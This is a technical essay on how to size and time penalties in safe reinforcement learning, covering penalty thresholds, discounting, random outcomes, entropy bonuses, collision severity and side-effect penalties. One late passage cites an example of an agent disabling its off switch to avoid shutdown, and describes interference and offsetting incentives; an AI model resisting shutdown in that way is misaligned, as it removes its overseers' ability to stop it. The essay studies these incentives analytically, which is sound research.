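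When the penalty $p$ is above the threshold, the optimal controller never fails from a viable state, so it never incurs the penalty. The values of viable states then don't depend on $p$, and raising it further doesn't change the optimum. In theory, a car would drive just as close to a wall under a penalty of a million as under the smallest sufficient one.

In continuous time, the main term of the penalty threshold grows as $e^{T_f/\tau}$, where $T_f$ is the time failure takes to arrive and $\tau = -1/\ln\gamma$ is the agent's time horizon. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, and 0.9 gives about 9.5. The required penalty is therefore very large when $T_f$ is much longer than the horizon.

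The paper illustrates this with a robot driving on a shelf. If the robot crosses the edge, it falls for a time $T_f$ and breaks on the ground. The reward favours the fall: the robot loses one point per second on the shelf, gains one per second in the air, and gets nothing at the far end of the shelf or on the ground. For a shelf of length $L$ and a driving speed $v$, the exact threshold is

$$p^* = \tau\left(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T_f/\tau} - \tau.$$

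The plots in the paper use $L = 1$ and $v = 0.2$, so the robot needs 5 seconds to drive from the edge to the far end. With a horizon of 1 second, the formula gives a threshold of 4.4 for a 1-second fall, 295 for a 5-second fall and about 43,900 for a 10-second fall. Shortening the horizon to 0.1 seconds raises the threshold for a 1-second fall from 4.4 to about 4,400.

However, a longer horizon doesn't always lower the threshold. At 10 seconds, the threshold for the same fall is 5.4, higher than at 1 second, because the deductions for driving to the far end now count almost in full. Without discounting, it would be 6, which is the 5 points deducted for the drive plus the 1 point the robot gains by falling.

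### How the task reward changes the threshold

A second example in *Safe Value Functions* shows that the required penalty can depend heavily on how the designer describes the task. A simplified satellite with limited thrust moves towards or away from a planet. It fails if its distance from the planet falls to 1, where it crashes, or rises to 15, where it leaves radio range. The goal is to rest at distance 10. The paper computes the value function on a grid of 401 by 301 states, with a discount factor of 0.6.

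If the satellite earns one point for resting at the goal and nothing anywhere else, any positive penalty is enough, because no irrecoverable state gives a reward that the penalty must outweigh. But such a sparse reward is hard to learn from, so designers often replace it with one that gives more guidance. Of the two replacements tested, one gives a point whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, regardless of speed. A satellite that crosses this band too fast to recover also collects the reward, which raises the required penalty to 111. At this discount factor, earning a point at every step forever gives a return of only 2.5, so the penalty is 44 times the highest possible return.

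The other replacement subtracts a point at high speed and also deducts reward for using the thruster. These deductions apply in many viable states and make safe behaviour look worse. The required penalty is 136.

Adding reward in viable states or deducting it in irrecoverable ones does not raise the threshold, and can lower it. Doing the reverse can raise it. A designer who doesn't know the exact boundary between the two kinds of state can still use this rule if some states are clearly viable. For example, rewarding a car for speed close to an obstacle requires a larger collision penalty than rewarding it only for reaching the destination.

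The theorem requires an upper limit on the time to failure. Smooth models often violate this condition, because a system that starts very close to the boundary of the viability kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. In a standard model of walking, for instance, some falls are unavoidable but take infinitely many steps. The authors consider this an artefact of the model, since real robots fall soon after losing their balance. The smooth satellite model also violates the condition, but on a finite grid the time to failure always has an upper limit.

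### When actions have random outcomes

Both results assume that the agent knows for certain what an action will lead to. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes, which they did not test. They choose a risk level $p$ and call an action $p$-safe if the agent can afterwards keep its probability of ever failing below $p$. All other actions are $p$-irrecoverable. They assume that a $p$-irrecoverable action leads to failure within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$, whatever the agent does next.

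As before, the argument compares extremes. At worst, a $p$-safe action leads to immediate failure with probability $p$ and otherwise earns $r_{\min}$ forever. At best, a $p$-irrecoverable action leads to failure only after $H$ steps and only with probability $q$. One of the resulting conditions on the penalty per step is

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p}.$$

The same appendix states that $q$ cannot exceed $p$. The denominator is then negative, because $\gamma^H$ is less than 1. Dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the condition becomes an upper limit on $C$ instead of a lower one. For rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is negative, and no penalty satisfies it.

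A numerical check confirms the error. With $p = q = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 10$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the fraction is −11.5. Under the appendix's rule, $C$ must exceed the largest of this number, a second bound and zero, which is 1.47 here. But at $C = 2$, the guaranteed value of the $p$-safe action is −100, while the $p$-irrecoverable action could be worth as much as −36. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the agent will prefer the safer action.

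The argument can be repaired if unsafe actions are riskier than safe ones by some margin. Suppose the agent can keep its risk at or below 1 per cent after every safe action, while every unsafe action leads to failure within ten steps with a higher probability $q$. The 1 per cent then replaces $p$ in the formula. A one-off penalty of 23 is enough at $q = 0.9$, but the required penalty rises to about 1,130 at $q = 0.1$ and about 12,100 at $q = 0.02$.

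At $q = 0.011$, the formula gives no valid penalty, even though the unsafe action is still riskier. After discounting, a 1.1 per cent chance of a crash ten steps away weighs less than a 1 per cent chance of a crash now. If the agent faces this choice, a larger penalty pushes it towards the riskier action.

Even without discounting, a finite penalty is only guaranteed to be large enough if the actions' failure probabilities differ by some minimum amount. Suppose one action earns $g$ more points than another but raises the probability of failure by $\Delta$. The penalty must exceed $g/\Delta$ to make the safer action preferable. In a deterministic system, $\Delta$ is 1 because one action always leads to failure and the other doesn't. As $\Delta$ shrinks towards zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

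*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives an example with two actions. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. The risky action costs 1 point and is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a dead end. The safe action costs 3 points and always reaches the goal. The risky action saves 2 points but adds 0.5 to the probability of failure, so the two have the same expected cost when the penalty for a dead end is 4 points. At that penalty, an agent that minimises expected cost may choose the risky action and fail half the time.

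The paper also proves that every problem of its type with finitely many states and actions has a finite threshold. When the penalty exceeds this threshold, the optimal policies have the highest possible probability of reaching the goal and, among policies with that probability, the lowest expected cost on successful runs. Such a problem has only finitely many fixed rules for choosing actions, so the nonzero differences between their failure probabilities cannot be arbitrarily small. This argument doesn't apply to a car whose risk rises smoothly with its speed, because the car can add arbitrarily little risk by going slightly faster. Any finite penalty may therefore leave some extra risk worth taking.

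Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but say that it is usually easy to guess. A value of 500 was large enough in all 21 of their planning problems. An infinite penalty does not work when every plan carries some risk. Every plan for climbing Mount Everest, for example, carries some risk of death, so all of them would have an infinite expected cost and the agent could not rank them. The paper instead proposes maximising the probability of success first and minimising the cost second. Its algorithm for doing this directly took at least ten times as long as solving the same problems with the finite penalty.

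Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn the same reasoning into a formula, which they call the minmax penalty. They consider tasks without discounting in which failure ends the episode, and set the reward for failure to

$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\right\}.$$

The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from any starting state and under any policy that is sure to finish. The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a state where these chances differ most, and $\kappa$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The reward range times $D$ bounds the reward the agent can gain by taking a risk, and dividing by $\kappa$ accounts for the gap in failure probabilities.

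The minimum in the definition of $\kappa$ should cover only pairs of policies with different failure probabilities. As written, it also includes pairs with identical probabilities, such as two equally safe routes to a goal, and these would make $\kappa$ zero. With this correction, $\kappa$ is 1 in a deterministic task.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below $\bar R$ gives optimal policies with the lowest possible probability of failure. In some tasks, a reward above $\bar R$ also gives a safe optimal policy, although they state that any such reward makes the optimal policy unsafe. Suppose rewards may range from −1 to 0, and the agent must choose between a safe exit with a reward of 0 and an unsafe one with a reward of −0.5. The formula gives −1, but the optimal policy already takes the safe exit at −0.5. The minmax penalty is better understood as protection against unfavourable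 task rewards than as the smallest penalty that works for a particular task.

With enough noise, no controller can rule out failure. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that a system with random disturbances generally cannot satisfy a constraint on its state with probability 1 without further assumptions, such as a limit on the size of the disturbances. *Safe Value Functions* predicts that its theorem will extend to noisy systems if some states allow the agent to withstand every disturbance. If no such states exist, it predicts that penalties will make the agent perform worse on the task, and it recommends other formulations, such as a constraint that permits a small risk.

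### When the policy itself is random

Randomness can also come from the agent. Many learning algorithms, including the widely used soft actor-critic, add a bonus for the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions. An even choice among four actions has an entropy of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and a policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero. The temperature, $\alpha$, sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus encourages exploration during training, but it also changes which policy is optimal.

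*Viability of Future Actions* extends the theory of penalties to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value including future entropy bonuses and penalties. An exponential is never zero, so every action has a nonzero probability, including those that leave the viability kernel. Therefore, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly.

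The penalty can still make unsafe actions as rare as the designer wants. If an unsafe action is to be at most a thousandth as likely as a particular safe one, its value has to be lower by $\alpha \ln 1000$, or $6.9\alpha$. At a temperature of 0.1 this is a difference of 0.69, and at a temperature of 1 it is 6.9. More generally, the proof shows that a sufficient penalty for keeping the probability of every unsafe action below $\delta$ has the form

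$$p > \frac{c_1 + \alpha\left(c_2 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}{k},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the rewards, the discount factor and the number of actions. It rises in a straight line with the temperature, but only logarithmically as $\delta$ becomes smaller. The number $k$ is the smallest discounted risk that the agent incurs by leaving the kernel. If the designer charges only for failure itself, $k$ shrinks exponentially with the time to failure, so the exponential growth of the penalty remains.

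Even a small probability of an irrecoverable event at each step adds up over a long run. For deployment, engineers often replace the random policy with its *mode*, which always takes the most likely action. The paper proves that the mode is safe when the penalty is above some finite value.

The first test of the theory uses a grid with a cliff. The agent has to cross from the bottom left corner to the right-hand column, and three cells in the bottom row are the cliff. The agent loses a point for every move until it reaches the goal or falls. In one version, a fence removes the moves that lead over the edge. A cell next to the fence has only three moves left, which limits the entropy there to $\ln 3$, about 1.10. As the temperature rises, the most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal.

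Without the fence, the agent can fall into the cliff, where it stays forever. It then receives no more negative rewards for moving and keeps collecting entropy bonuses, just as it would at the goal, so only the penalty makes the cliff worse than the goal. The computed policies become safer as the penalty rises and less safe as the temperature rises. Any fixed penalty fails at a high enough temperature, even if the agent always takes its most probable action.

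The paper then uses soft actor-critic to train agents on two simulated robots, with 25 training runs per temperature. In testing, the policy's mode controls the robot while random disturbances alter its actions. One robot is a pendulum that starts upright. Its reward increases as its lean approaches 40 degrees, an angle its motor is too weak to hold, and falling beyond 90 degrees brings a 90-point penalty. The other is a one-legged hopper that is penalized for losing its upright posture. This penalty is 500 in the paper's text but 300 in its list of settings.

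| Robot and size of disturbance | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, up to 1.0 | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, up to 1.6 | 0% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| Hopper, none | 93% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hopper, up to 0.5 | 31% | 54% | 92% | 83% |

The percentages are the share of test episodes without failure. Higher temperatures make both robots much more resistant to disturbances, though not every increase helps. The pendulum leans less, and the hopper moves more slowly. In some high-temperature runs, the hopper stands still, which is safe but doesn't accomplish the task.

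Each robot's penalty stayed fixed in these experiments, but the results are consistent with the finding that penalties must rise with temperature. Failure ended the episode in both tasks, so the robot lost any future entropy bonuses. This loss works like an extra penalty that grows with the temperature.

### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

In theory, the designer of a deterministic system could skip these calculations and choose a very large penalty. But the proofs assume that the agent has already found the optimal policy, and an oversized penalty can make that policy harder to learn.

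Nangue Tasse and colleagues measure this effect on a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without entering lava. A random action replaces the agent's chosen one in a quarter of its steps. They vary the penalty for lava between 0 and 5. With small penalties, the agent converges to policies that often end in the lava, and with large ones it takes longer to converge. Thomas and colleagues find a similar trade-off in simulated robots, where a larger $C$ led to fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

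A simple calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose an agent updates its estimate of an action's value by moving a tenth of the way towards each new result. The action is good, but a random slip leads to failure once. With a penalty of 10, this accident lowers the estimate by about 1 point, and it takes 22 accident-free tries to bring the error below 0.1. With a penalty of 1,000, the estimate falls by about 100 points, and recovery takes 66 tries. The agent is also unlikely to make those tries, because the action's estimated value is now so low.

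To avoid choosing the penalty by hand, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate it during training. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives as its reward the lowest value it has estimated so far minus the highest. This rule leaves out the division by $\kappa$, which would require knowing the failure probabilities of all policies. They argue that the penalty will still grow in an unpredictable environment, because each accident lowers the value estimates. On the lava grid, the learned penalty rose with the probability of a random action.

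They also tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ends the episode. The method had far fewer collisions than a standard algorithm and two constrained ones, but also earned lower returns. In a version where collisions did not end the episode, it still had the fewest violations but had difficulty earning rewards. The formula doesn't cover that version because it assumes failure ends the episode. The results support the learned penalty as a practical rule but do not test the exact threshold.

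A large penalty can also make a neural network's value estimates less reliable near the boundary of the viability kernel. In an exact value function, each state has its own value, and a penalty above the threshold affects only states outside the kernel. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so a change on one side of the boundary also alters its estimates on the other. Suppose ordinary returns lie between 0 and 100 and the penalty for failure is 9,100. An error of 1 per cent in the estimate for a failure state is then 91 points, almost as large as the whole range of ordinary returns. If part of this error spreads to nearby states, the agent may avoid viable states unnecessarily or mistake an irrecoverable state for a viable one.

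*Safe Value Functions* recommends the smallest sufficient penalty, and leaves open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values or the controller. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, from 2026, still describes the lack of formal guarantees as a key limitation of the predominant methods, which build safety into the training objective. Its own method guarantees safety by restricting the actions the network can output, but requires a known model of the dynamics.

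## When should the penalty be charged, and for which collisions?

Discounting shrinks a penalty that is applied only at the crash, so the designer has to make it larger to compensate for the delay. A designer who can recognise irrecoverable states can instead apply the penalty as soon as the agent enters one.

### At the crash or at the point of no return

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer charges a one-off penalty together with the action that makes failure unavoidable. The agent can still collect reward until the crash $H$ steps later, so a sufficient penalty is anything above

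$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

A penalty applied at the crash has to exceed this amount divided by $\gamma^H$. A penalty applied early never has to be larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the failure takes.

| Situation | Penalty at the crash | Penalty at the point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.99$, 10 steps to failure | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| $\gamma = 0.99$, 450 steps to failure | 9,100 | 99 |
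| $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 steps to failure | 376,000 | 10 |
| Robot on a shelf, 10-second fall, 1-second horizon | 43,900 | 2.0 |

The last row shows the same change for the robot that drives off a shelf, using the rewards from that example. *Safe Value Functions* connects this effect with the engineering maxim "fail fast", which here means that if one unviable state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. An early penalty should also speed up learning, because the robot receives it when it makes the decision that caused the trouble.

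*Viability of Future Actions* gives the exact condition under which a cost may be charged before failure. Let $c(s,a)$ be a nonnegative cost and $\rho = \sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$ its discounted total. The cost is a *dynamic indicator* of the failure set if, from every viable state, the expected value of $\rho$ is positive for every policy that might fail and zero for every policy that never does. The simplest dynamic indicator charges 1 for each step into the failure set. Others charge earlier, in the irrecoverable states that lead to it, and can lower the required penalty.

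The definition does not allow false alarms. If the cost is positive for even one action that keeps the agent viable, some safe policy takes that action and is penalized. Suppose a car can reach its destination through a narrow street or by a detour that loses 5 points. The street is safe, but the designer's label marks it as irrecoverable, and the early charge is 99 points. The agent will always take the detour. Even if the label is wrong on only one trip in ten, the average penalty for using the street is 9.9 points, so the agent still avoids it. A larger penalty makes the loss from false labels worse, although it leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the labels are correct.

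Missing an irrecoverable state does less damage than a false alarm, provided the designer keeps a sufficient penalty for the crash itself, so it is better for labels to err towards treating states as recoverable. For a car heading for a large wall, the designer can compute the stopping distance on a dry road and apply the penalty only when the car is too close to stop even there. On a slippery road, this label will miss some irrecoverable states but raise no false alarms.

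The saving may be small, however. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall, on a road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², half the dry-road figure. If it starts braking 10 metres too late, it hits the wall 4.7 seconds later. The dry-road label flags the danger 3.8 seconds after braking starts, so most of the discounting remains.

### Warnings before the point of no return

Many driving reward functions penalize danger in general. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe a common term based on the *time to collision*, the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which it closes. When this time falls below a threshold, the agent receives a penalty that is either constant or, more realistically, proportional to the inverse of the time left. They prefer time to collision over distance because a small gap between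 two cars at equal speed may not be critical, and they recommend combining it with a penalty for the collision itself.

Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the car's speed as well as its time to collision. A car that can only brake cannot avoid a collision once its gap is shorter than $v^2/2a$, or equivalently once its time to collision is below $v/2a$. With braking at 8 m/s², this boundary is 0.5 seconds at 30 km/h, 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 130 km/h. A fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds therefore penalizes the car at 30 km/h for a full second in which it could still stop, while at 130 km/h the penalty begins about three quarters of a second after the collision has become unavoidable. A threshold that rises with speed would fit better. Penalizing viable states can still be deliberate, as a margin against weak brakes, but it changes which policy is optimal.

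Safety filters provide another early signal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines how a filter can replace several unsafe proposals with the same action, so the agent cannot tell them apart. Designers therefore often subtract a penalty whenever the filter intervenes, commonly the squared distance between the proposed action and the safe one. The penalty also changes the agent's objective, and an overcautious filter will produce the same false alarms as a wrong label.

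*Potential-based shaping* gives early warnings that leave the optimal policy alone. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The discounted total of potential-based shaping rewards depends only on the starting state, so it cannot change the ranking of policies. Suppose the potential is −100 in irrecoverable states and 0 everywhere else, including after the crash, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent loses 99 points on entering an irrecoverable state, gains 1 point at every step it remains there, and gains 100 points at the crash. After discounting, the gains equal the loss.

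A wrong label therefore doesn't change the optimal policy. Because the shaping leaves that policy unchanged, it also doesn't reduce the penalty needed at the crash. It helps only with learning. A designer who wants a smaller crash penalty has to add a charge that the agent doesn't get back, and then the labels have to be correct.

*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) tests a related idea with unreliable labels. It trains a score for each state from a language model's rankings and rewards the agent for changes in the score. When the rankings for part of a small grid are inconsistent, the rewards there shrink towards zero, so the agent gets little guidance but isn't strongly misled. In one grid task, the researchers also subtracted a constant from the reward at every step. Using the score directly as a reward made learning sensitive to this constant, and many values kept the agent from converging.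 Rewarding changes in the score was more robust.

Shaping can also be temporary. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves. Once the shaping ends, the optimal policy is the intended one. A designer could likewise apply a penalty before a collision is certain, then fade it out after it has helped the agent find safe behaviour.

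At the other extreme, a designer can omit the collision penalty. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do so to keep a racing agent from avoiding other cars and the track's edge excessively. A crash ends the episode, so the agent loses all later reward. At full throttle the reward is 5 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ this loss can reach 500 points. But like a late penalty, the loss is discounted more the further away the crash is. If safety required half throttle forever, which is worth 125 points, an agent would earn more by driving at full throttle and crashing 29 or more steps later.

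The researchers tested the trained policy on a one-tenth-scale car at an intersection, with ten trials per direction. It avoided 80 per cent of collisions with a car from the right, 60 per cent head-on and 70 per cent from the left. A conventional planner avoided 70, 10 and 60 per cent respectively. They did not compare the policy with one trained under a collision penalty, so the results don't isolate the effect of omitting the penalty.

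### Collisions that nothing could prevent

Sometimes the agent is in an irrecoverable state before it makes its first decision, for example because a pedestrian steps out from behind a van a few metres ahead. Training scenarios designed to be dangerous can contain many such cases. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to generate collisions for testing driving software. It labels a collision avoidable if, at some sampled moment shortly before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side, or more space ahead than its stopping distance plus 1.5 metres. In one set-up, about 40 per cent of the collisions were labelled avoidable with the simulator's standard autopilot and 84 per cent with a learned controller. The test is rough because it doesn't check whether the car had time to move into the space beside it.

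A flat collision penalty doesn't affect which action the agent prefers if every action leads to a crash at the same step. Suppose the crash comes at step 3, the penalty is 1,000 and $\gamma = 0.99$. One action earns 2 points before the crash and another earns 5. Their returns are −968.3 and −965.3. The difference is 3 points, and would be the same with a penalty of 10 or a million. If the extra reward comes from speed, the agent will prefer to hit the obstacle at a higher speed.

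If the timing of a crash can vary, discounting reduces the penalty for a later crash, whatever its force. This does little harm when a car brakes in a straight line, because braking both delays the impact and softens it. But a later impact can also be more forceful. A lorry whose brakes have failed on a long descent might either steer into a gravel bank after 1 second, at 15 m/s, or stay on the road and hit a wall after 10 seconds, at 25 m/s. The second impact has 2.8 times as much energy. With one decision per second, a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1,000, the discounted penalty is 990 for the bank and 904 for the wall. The agent therefore chooses the wall, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference.

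A penalty proportional to the square of the speed reverses the choice. Per unit of weight, the penalty is now 223 points for the bank and 565 for the wall. However, the controller still receives the penalty at impact, so discounting can undo the improvement. If the controller acts 20 times a second with the same discount factor, the two impacts are 180 steps apart. The discounted penalty for the wall is then less than half that for the bank, even though the wall impact is harder. The designer has to raise $\gamma$ along with the decision rate, or use no discounting in these short emergencies.

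A fixed penalty applied at the point of no return still gives the agent no reason, after that point, to prefer a soft impact to a hard one. A reward that covers behavior both before and after that point needs one penalty for making the collision unavoidable and a further penalty, at impact, for its severity.

### Paying by severity

Abouelazm and colleagues criticise flat penalties for treating a minor bump like a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. One alternative in their review is $-x\,(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the car's speed at impact and $x$ is a weight. Other designs vary the penalty according to whether the car hits a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fixed object, or according to the damage to the car. Damage is easy to obtain in a simulator but extremely difficult to calculate on a real road.

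Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, compared a flat penalty with one that reflects injuries. Their simulated car faced collisions 0.25 to 1.5 seconds away at speeds of 1 to 30 m/s, with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby. It controlled both steering and brakes, and the people and vehicles around it took no evasive action. One reward subtracted a point for every pedestrian or car occupant in a collision. The other weighted each person by an estimated risk from accident research. For a pedestrian hit at $v$ km/h, the risk of death is

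$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,6.9-0.09v}},$$

which is about 1.5 per cent at 30 km/h, 8 per cent at 50 km/h and 57 per cent at 80 km/h. For car occupants, the formula is the fourth power of the change in speed, in miles per hour, divided by 71.

The table gives the resulting probability of severe injury to pedestrians, in per cent.

| Time to collision and speed | Braking in a straight line | Flat penalty | Injury penalty |
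|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 10 m/s | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | 5.40 | 2.46 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | 6.08 | 2.86 | 3.49 |
| 0.75 s, 10 m/s | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 s, 30 m/s | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.63 |

Much of the improvement over braking comes from steering, since even the flat penalty cuts the risk roughly in half or more at 0.5 seconds. The injury penalty usually lowers the risk further, but at 0.5 seconds and 30 m/s it does worse than the flat penalty for both pedestrians and car occupants. The paper's text names a different exception, at 0.75 seconds, where its table shows the injury penalty slightly ahead. Porav and Newman scored all the policies with the formulas that the injury penalty uses, which favours that penalty. They report no spread, so it is unclear how much of the difference is chance.

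Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected Collision Avoidance Driving Strategy Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to deal with a car that runs a red light at 60 km/h. The agent took control one second before impact. If it crashed, its penalty was the driver's injury severity score, estimated from the change in speed and the part of the car that was damaged. In 30 simulated trials for each of three scenarios, the agents' average injury score was 8.9 per cent of that of human drivers and 6.3 per cent of that of an emergency braking system. Both comparisons favoured the agents, because the people had no warning and drove with a simulator's wheel and pedals, and the braking system reacted only to objects within 3 metres in front.

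Kim and colleagues gave two agents the same injury penalty and also rewarded one of them for approaching its destination. The agent with the destination reward did slightly better. After dodging the first car, it drove on across the intersection, while the other agent often failed to avoid traffic from behind or from the side. Because both agents had the same injury penalty, the experiment does not show how a penalty based on severity compares with a flat one.

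A severity penalty must also specify whose injuries count. Kim and colleagues count only injuries to the driver of the agent's own car. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) estimates harm to each road user from an effective collision speed, which depends on the other party's share of the total mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 14 m/s, this speed is 13.3 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.7 m/s for the car. The paper multiplies harm by the probability of collision at each step of a planned trajectory. This measure is available before impact, and it still distinguishes hard crashes from soft ones when a collision is certain.

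*How to Brake?* (2025) applies a similar idea to a line of vehicles, where harm depends on the squared relative speed and the masses. The middle vehicle can collide with the vehicles ahead and behind, so braking harder may reduce one harm and increase the other. The paper treats contact at zero relative speed as harmless and does not count it as a collision.

Penalising soft collisions lightly is dangerous when the agent also earns reward for progress. Under the pedestrian formula, the penalty for an impact at 10 km/h is only 0.0025 points. If the car earns 0.01 points per metre, it gains by pushing a pedestrian aside to move one metre further. Porav and Newman's agents had no progress reward, so they could not gain this way. In general, the penalty needs a fixed part large enough to deter avoidable collisions, plus a part that grows with severity. In the formula $-x(v^2+0.5)$, the fixed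 part is $0.5x$, so $x$ must be at least twice the threshold for a flat penalty.

### Irreversible losses the agent did not cause

Designers can also penalise irreversible changes in general, so that they do not have to list every vase a robot might break. They then have to decide which changes to charge to the agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state after each action with a *baseline state* and give the agent

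$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a robot will walk around a vase but still break eggs for an omelette.

To measure the deviation, they define the reachability $R(x;y)$ as the expected value of $\gamma_r^N$ under the best policy, where $N$ is the number of steps from state $x$ to state $y$ and $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the probability of ever reaching $y$. The simplest penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the *unreachability* of the baseline. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all states:

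$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose a room's state is defined only by which of its ten vases are intact, so there are 1,024 states. With all ten intact, the agent can reach every state by breaking vases. After it breaks one, half the states are out of reach and the penalty is 0.5. After two it is 0.75, and after all ten it is 0.999. The penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds half as much as the one before.

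Relative reachability can also penalize collisions before they happen. If a crash is permanent, an agent that enters an irrecoverable state can no longer reach any viable state, so the penalty rises before the impact. The agent doesn't need a list of irrecoverable states, but it does need to know which states it can still reach, and that is just as hard to compute.

The baseline determines which losses the penalty covers. The *starting-state baseline* compares the present with the beginning of the episode. In the Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who will eat it. Eating the dish makes the starting state unreachable, though the agent did not cause this. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this incentive *interference*.

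The *inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in the Vase test, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

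The *stepwise inaction baseline* replaces only the agent's latest action with inaction. The penalty then applies once per change, and the agent gains nothing by undoing a good deed. Comparing only the two resulting states would miss delayed damage, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and when it breaks later, it also breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore continue both versions of events under inaction and compare the whole sequences.

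The experiments used simple agents trained on small grids for 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds per setting. In the Box test, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The table shows how relative reachability performed.

| Baseline | Sushi: lets the person eat | Vase: leaves it off the belt | Box: avoids the corner |
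|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | yes | only without discounting, and if the penalty counts losses alone | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

Plain unreachability failed the Box test with every baseline, because both routes move the box irreversibly and incur the maximum penalty. *Attainable utility*, which compares how much reward the agent could obtain under a set of alternative reward functions, also passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. These results are a proof of concept under favourable conditions, since the researchers tuned $\beta$ separately for each penalty and test, using a performance score hidden from the agent, and simulated inaction with a perfect model of the environment.

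*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) shows that a single-step comparison can miss much of an action's effect. In its example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables the off switch within two steps, and the only alternative reward is one point for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at once is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty for disabling it at once is the difference, which is exactly 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper's remedy is again to simulate what happens later under each choice.

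Inaction is a poor baseline for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. The problem is worse for the car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from a pedestrian. If it neither brakes nor accelerates, it hits the pedestrian, so accelerating may cause no additional loss of reachability. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the car may even be penalised for stopping in time. Following the road would be a more sensible baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define for all tasks.

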